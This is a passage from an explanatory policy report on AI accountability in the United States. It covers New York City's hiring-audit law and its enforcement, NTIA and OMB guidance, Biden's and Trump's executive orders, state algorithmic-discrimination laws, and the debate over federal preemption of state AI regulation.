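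The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios (the ratios used in the four-fifths rule) below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers may have a financial reason to withhold bad results. By their calculation, fines under the law could not exceed $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case. The pattern is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, though the researchers could not prove that they were.

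In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from employers that included only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. A central public archive, like the one in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have prevented this.

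Missing data also weakened the audits. Suppose an audit covers 400 men, of whom 200 pass, and 400 women, of whom 170 pass. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.85. If another 200 women did not state their sex and only 60 of them passed, the true ratio is 0.77. After accounting for applicants whose race or sex was unknown, Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could be below the four-fifths threshold.

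They also criticised the measurements for not reflecting how employers use the tools. When a tool gives scores, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. But an employer might interview only the top 5%, and one group can be nearly absent there even if both groups do equally well against the median. Cen and Alur (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024) add that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, so these are the conditions in which Data & Society expected auditors to go easy on their clients.

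Enforcement was weak too. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies on complaints, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites the public to report employers that skipped the audit. Applicants who have not been told about a tool are unlikely to report it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 possible violations in the published audits of 32 companies, where DCWP had found one problem.

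DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study that is closer to an impact assessment, but only for the city's own workforce. The study must cover how such tools affect hiring and daily work and include any feedback from employees.

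New York's record tests only part of the NTIA proposal, because Local Law 144 puts no duty on software developers and lacks the proposal's requirements to consult, file with an agency and make changes. Employers' apparent reluctance to publish bad results supports Data & Society's view that companies should not control disclosure. But the Comptroller's findings also raise a doubt about the proposal, since an agency that missed most of the problems in simple tables of selection rates would struggle with impact assessments, which are longer and require far more judgement.

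### Objections from both sides

Free-market critics object to the burden of mandatory algorithmic assessments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has compared them to environmental reviews, which can delay projects for years. The comparison is awkward for Data & Society, which used environmental law as a model. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that full environmental impact statements took an average of four and a half years. Most federal projects don't need one, and a law on algorithms could likewise reserve full assessments for systems that decide who gets a job or a home. But companies may update software every few weeks, and the NTIA comment does not specify how large a change would require a new assessment.

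The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, also says that complying with a growing number of state and city rules is complex. This is partly an argument for a single federal system, which Data & Society wanted. Data & Society's comment argued that even companies willing to assess their products struggle without clear rules and a market that rewards the effort.

Thierer and others add that existing law already forbids discrimination, whether by a person or a program. Data & Society answered that victims often lack the evidence to use that law. In New York, the threat of a discrimination suit seems to be one reason employers keep audits private, so existing law may discourage the disclosure that would help victims enforce it. Lawmakers could protect employers that publish their audits, but that would weaken the lawsuits the disclosure was supposed to support. The NTIA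 comment does not resolve this conflict.

The AI Now Institute, which published Oduro's essay on Black Women Best, argued in 2023 that audits can leave the work of finding and proving harm to the people with the fewest resources, while companies treat bias as a technical flaw they can fix. Under New York's law, even students trained for the task usually failed to find a notice or an audit, which supports this argument. The NTIA proposal would move most of the work to developers and a federal agency, but the public would still have a lot to do. A tenants' group might receive dozens of requests to comment on screening products, and the proposal would fund independent assessors but does not mention money for the group.

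### What NTIA adopted

NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024, after receiving more than 1,400 comments. It recommended that the government require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems as needed, and called for standard disclosures, guidelines for auditors, and national registries of high-risk systems and AI incidents. These recommendations overlap with Data & Society's proposals for testing and publication, but many other commenters had asked for similar things, so the overlap doesn't prove that Oduro influenced the report. NTIA left out the most demanding part of her proposal, a general duty to consult affected communities under an agency that could then order changes. NTIA could not impose its recommendations itself, and Congress has not made them a general legal duty.

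### Who defines harm

Any agency running such a system would have to decide which harms count. Oduro and Kneese argued in 2024 that officials need social scientists as well as engineers for this. Oduro's 2025 article with Marwick, Johnson and Meyer looks at how such experts get officials to listen to them. Its two case studies are the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of researchers and public officials that Data & Society runs, and the consortium that advised the US AI Safety Institute. Oduro had led Data & Society's involvement in the consortium.

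The article describes a persistent split between technical research and work from the humanities and social sciences. It favours lasting relationships between researchers and officials, but these are hard to build because the two groups do not meet on equal terms, so it recommends that academics use existing, little-known routes into government. The case studies come from settings the authors' own institute knew from the inside, which gives good access but makes it harder to judge how typical the experience was.

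Relationships with officials can also disappear quickly. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission. Researchers who depend on good relations with an agency may also become reluctant to criticise it, a risk the NTIA comment had identified in auditors. Researchers are also far more likely than a rejected tenant or job applicant to have time to build those relations.

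## Turning voluntary principles into binding rules

In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the dangers of AI systems. Companies are free to ignore it, and those that adopt it decide for themselves how much risk to accept. In Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (7 July 2023), Chen, Friedler and Oduro called such frameworks important guides but said the government could not simply hope that industry would adopt them. They point to three legal routes to enforceable protections: guidance that binds federal agencies, enforcement of existing civil-rights law, and new statutes.

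### Why reducing risk is not enough

Chen, Friedler and Oduro treat a risk as a probability, such as the chance that a system will unjustly deny someone a benefit. They argue that lowering that probability is not enough, because some harms are certain and people's rights deserve protection however unlikely the harm is.

Suppose a fraud detector wrongly cuts off 500 of 50,000 benefit claimants a year, and better testing halves that number. A risk manager could fairly call this a success, but 250 people would still lose money they were entitled to, and better testing would not give them an explanation or an appeal. The argument for binding rights works best for procedural rights such as these, because a right never to suffer an error would rule out human caseworkers as well as software.

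The comment's own examples of certain harm are weaker: the energy that large language models consume and the poor pay of the people who label their data. Both are real harms, but neither involves a decision about someone's job, home or benefits, and the Blueprint contains little about them.

Oduro's later essays give better evidence against relying on voluntary standards. In *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*, Oduro (2024) pointed out that NIST's July 2024 draft on the misuse of powerful models explicitly left out discrimination. NIST included harmful bias among the twelve risks in its guide to generative AI, but the final version gave less specific advice on it than the draft had. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalled asking at a NIST workshop in November 2023 that every working group of the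 planned AI Safety Institute consider civil society's concerns. NIST did not act on her request, and it changed its proposed group on society and technology to one on safety and security.

NIST broke no rule by doing so, because nothing required it to cover discrimination. Its priorities changed again under Trump. *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's members and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead.

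### The six actions

The first of the comment's six actions was to apply the Blueprint across the federal government. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was already preparing AI guidance that agencies would have to follow. Chen, Friedler and Oduro wanted the guidance to cover federal grants as well.

Two omissions from the government's AI inventories show why the comment rejected an exemption for law enforcement. An executive order that Trump signed in December 2020 requires agencies to publish these inventories every year. The Justice Department left out a tool that scores federal prisoners to help decide who qualifies for early release, although its own research arm had found racial bias in the tool. The Department of Homeland Security left out the facial recognition in a border agency's app, which worked badly for Black asylum seekers. Even complete entries held little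 more than a short summary, so the comment proposed adding bias tests and impact assessments.

The second action was to steer AI towards goals the government had chosen, such as preventing cancer deaths or protecting crops from global warming. If AI could not plausibly help with a goal, the government should not support its use there.

Chen, Friedler and Oduro's third proposal was to ban some uses of AI. Police would not be allowed to use affective computing, which claims to detect emotions from a person's face or voice. They doubted that it would ever work, and thought that a version that did work would threaten freedom of thought. Better testing could address the first objection but not the second, so this is their clearest example of a right that risk management cannot protect. They would also forbid requiring people to accept constant surveillance to get basic needs such as housing. The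 EU has since banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but that ban does not cover the police.

The fourth action, on work, would require a doctor's opinion on any medical decision and give a hiring manager the final say on any ranking of candidates. This would protect the public and save jobs, though it would protect no one if the manager simply accepted the ranking. The comment also called for data-labelling jobs to become well-paid American ones, which would not help the overseas workers whose conditions it condemned.

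The last two actions were to invest public money in computer science teaching and sociotechnical research, and to work with Congress on AI legislation guided by the Blueprint.

### Company promises and coalition letters

Two weeks later, on 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including promises to test models before release. So the July comment could not have been a reply to these commitments, and Oduro's 2024 essay does not discuss them.

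Castro and Omaar (2023), in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks*, welcomed the voluntary commitments because the government can draw them up and revise them much faster than laws. Morar, in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, warned that they would fall short without stronger enforcement and clear timelines. Both points seem right, but speed helps a rejected job applicant less than a promise that someone can enforce.

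The White House had also said it was preparing an executive order. On 3 August the Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, and eight other organisations urged President Biden to use the order to make the Blueprint binding on all federal agencies, contractors and grantees. Data & Society signed the letter as an institution. The signatories argued that biased systems are broken, so the government should not buy them. Under their proposal, agencies would have 90 days to submit plans and a year to carry them out, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security.

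The Center for American Progress (2023) sent a second letter on 5 September with more than 60 signatories, including trade unions, disability groups and, again, Data & Society. Both letters went further than the July comment, which had treated OMB's guidance as the way to apply the Blueprint. The coalition said the guidance would not be enough without an order making the Blueprint itself government policy, and that following NIST's framework was no substitute.

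### The executive order and OMB's memoranda

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed OMB to require minimum practices wherever agencies' AI affected people's rights or safety, and to draw them from both the Blueprint and NIST's framework, but it did not make the Blueprint itself binding. The result was closer to what Chen, Friedler and Oduro had proposed in July than to what the coalition had demanded.

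OMB published a draft within days. Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023), dated 5 December, supported it, especially the rule that agencies must not use a system that fails the minimum practices. Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024) credits the response to Friedler and Chen, not Oduro. They praised OMB for listing uses that it presumed to affect rights, so that agencies would not have to prove known harms again. The draft covered "deciding" someone's immigration or detention status, and they wanted it to cover risk assessments too, so that an agency could not avoid the rules by having an officer use a score to make the final decision.

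OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. For AI that affected rights, agencies had to look for discrimination and reduce it, consult affected communities, tell people about adverse decisions and offer human review. They had until 1 December to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The memorandum covered law-enforcement agencies but exempted intelligence agencies and national security systems. The inventories also improved, with agencies reporting more than 1,700 uses of AI in December 2024, over twice as many as the year before.

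For about a year, parts of the Blueprint were binding within the federal government. They did not apply to a private landlord's screening score or a state's unemployment system. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 on 3 April.

Under the replacement, agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, or else stop using it. OMB removed the separate duty to identify and reduce algorithmic discrimination, which was the part closest to Oduro's concerns. Friedler told New York legislators in January 2026 that both administrations had required safeguards like the Blueprint's for AI the government buys. That is true for testing and human review, but much less so for protections against discrimination.

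### Enforcement and Congress

The second route was to enforce existing law. In April 2023 the Justice Department, the EEOC and two consumer-protection agencies had jointly promised to apply it to automated systems, and the July comment urged agencies with such powers to use them. That August the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered this by reapplying with a later date of birth.

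This case was easy because someone had written the age limits into the software. When a system discriminates through proxies, an agency usually has to rely on disparate impact, the theory that the Trump administration has told agencies to stop pursuing. In their December 2023 comment, Friedler and Chen asked for far more technical staff at the enforcement agencies, but more staff alone would not have protected this kind of enforcement from a change of president.

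A statute would be harder to undo, but Congress has not passed one. The Algorithmic Accountability Act has failed repeatedly. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2024, would ban discriminatory algorithms in areas such as jobs and housing and require independent audits. Another Markey bill, the Eliminating BIAS Act, would put civil-rights offices in agencies that use AI. The criminal-justice reform group JLUSA was still campaigning for it in January 2026, warning that unmonitored algorithms could automate discrimination against immigrants (JLUSA, 2026).

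### State laws

With Congress stalled, the states have become the main source of new law. In April 2024, legislators from Colorado, Connecticut and Texas met to defend their bills while civil-rights groups and industry fought over the details. Colorado's Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, was used to dire predictions about legislation. Fortune (2024) reported that civil-rights and labour groups wanted more disclosure and more scope for people to sue.

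Colorado enacted its bill the following month. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but legislators delayed the start date from February to June 2026 and then passed a new bill, SB 26-189. Digital Policy Alert's *Non-discrimination requirement in Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* records its adoption on 14 May 2026 and a start date of 1 January 2027. Assistant Majority Leader Jennifer Bacon said in Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) that people who lose a home, a job or health care to an automated decision deserve to know the criteria and to have mistakes corrected. The Blueprint's notice and explanation principle calls for much the same.

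Two other laws took effect in January 2026. Illinois bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, or from using zip codes as a proxy for one. Texas forbids AI designed with the intent to discriminate, and under its law a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Amazon's résumé tool, which nobody designed to reject women, would probably have been lawful in Texas and unlawful in Illinois under these laws.

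New York has considered something closer to Oduro's full programme. The New York AI Act would make companies warn people before using AI in important decisions and let them opt out or appeal. It would also require independent audits and reports to regulators, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation that supports it, and people could sue companies that broke the law. A separate New York bill follows the Blueprint's principles and is named after it. In March 2026, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* still listed that bill as only introduced.

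### Burdens, benefits and politics

At a public hearing on the New York AI Act on 15 January 2026, industry groups argued against binding rules. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) summarises the testimony and reports their objections in detail, though it is not a neutral account because Gonzalez is the bill's Senate sponsor.

Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, which represents 550 technology companies, said that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, so companies would feel pressure to hire whoever gave favourable results. He added that notice five days before every decision would tire consumers, and that small businesses could not afford a human review of every appeal. Alex Alonso, from an association of human-resources managers, said that New York City's unclear hiring law had led employers to do more than it required or to delay using the tools. His claim that employers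 did more than the law required seems inconsistent with how few audits researchers found there.

Adam Thierer made a similar argument about cost in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. He wrote that a simple change to a privacy policy can already cost a start-up more than $6,000 in legal fees, and he expected small firms not to survive the extra paperwork.

Danny Manimbo of the auditing firm Schellman replied at the hearing that accredited bodies already certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. His firm would gain from compulsory audits. The standard covers how a company manages AI, so a certificate would not show that a particular hiring tool treats Black applicants fairly. Friedler answered the point about cost by noting that many vendors already meet similar requirements to sell to the federal government. Her answer is persuasive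 for large vendors but less so for a start-up with no government customers. Oduro and her co-authors had shared Spyropoulos's worry about friendly auditors, but treated it as a reason to fund audits differently.

Senator Michelle Hinchey accused the industry witnesses of contradicting themselves by saying both that existing law was adequate and that the country needed a national standard. These positions are compatible if a national law is only their second choice. But the witnesses also conceded that algorithms discriminate, and victims who rely on existing law still have trouble getting evidence.

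Critics also complained that the Blueprint ignored AI's benefits. When it was released in 2022, Castro said it vilified the technology and would make it harder to compete with China. At the New York hearing, Alonso said heavy regulation could disrupt projects like Opportunity@Work, which uses AI to connect workers without degrees to employers. Senator John Liu asked him how a requirement to disclose the use of AI would stop such a project, and by Gonzalez's account got no direct answer. The Blueprint's foreword does mention farming, storm forecasts and medical diagnosis, but almost all the rest is about harm. The July comment covered benefits more fully, with proposals on cancer and crops.

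Opponents also call the approach political. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, quote Thierer's complaint that California and New York would revive the "old Biden administration woke AI playbook". Trump's January 2025 order on AI called for systems free from "engineered social agendas". Smith replies that bias is a matter of scientific evidence, and that a tool that makes more errors about one group does so whoever is president. This answers only part of the charge, because deciding which disparities are unjustified and who must pay to remove them is a political choice, and a Democratic White House wrote the Blueprint. But the inventories began under Trump, and his OMB kept most of the procedural safeguards.

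### The effort to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Chen and Oduro (2025) argued in *There's No Reason to Ban State AI Regulation*, published on 18 June, that the ban would hold back innovation, weaken protections for workers and consumers, and strengthen the largest technology companies. The ban would block state action against discriminatory software in government programmes and against algorithms that landlords use to set rents. They predicted that the idea would return if Congress dropped it from the budget bill.

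The brief is the clearest public product of Oduro's work on state policy, which she now leads at Data & Society. In 2023 she and her co-authors looked mainly to the White House and Congress, but in the brief, two years later, her emphasis shifted to defending the states' freedom to act without them. Friedler, her co-author from 2023, testified at the New York hearing.

The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The ban had critics in both parties, including 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general (Gundani, 2025). As Chen and Oduro had predicted, the proposal came back. Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill that autumn. Reason (2025) reported that they had backed away by early December and that a separate bill seemed unlikely to get the 60 Senate votes it needed.

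Trump then signed an executive order without Congress on 11 December 2025. Schneier (2025) had noted in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that a leaked draft met resistance even from some Republican state leaders. The final order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws that the administration considered onerous. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that the ban might force AI models to give false results.

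The task force still has to persuade judges. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer told Congress not to wait for the courts. He argued that conflicting state rules discourage investment and make it harder for AI companies to operate nationally. BSA, the software industry's trade association, told Illinois legislators in April 2026 that it preferred a single national law, but accepted that states were leading, as they had on privacy. A national law that protected people as well as Colorado's would address much of this complaint without leaving applicants worse off. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

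A newer, narrower bill, the Great American AI Act, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. Colorado's and Illinois's rules mostly concern how companies use AI to make decisions about people, so much of their content might survive, depending on how courts interpret "development". As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed this bill or any other general override, and Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January.
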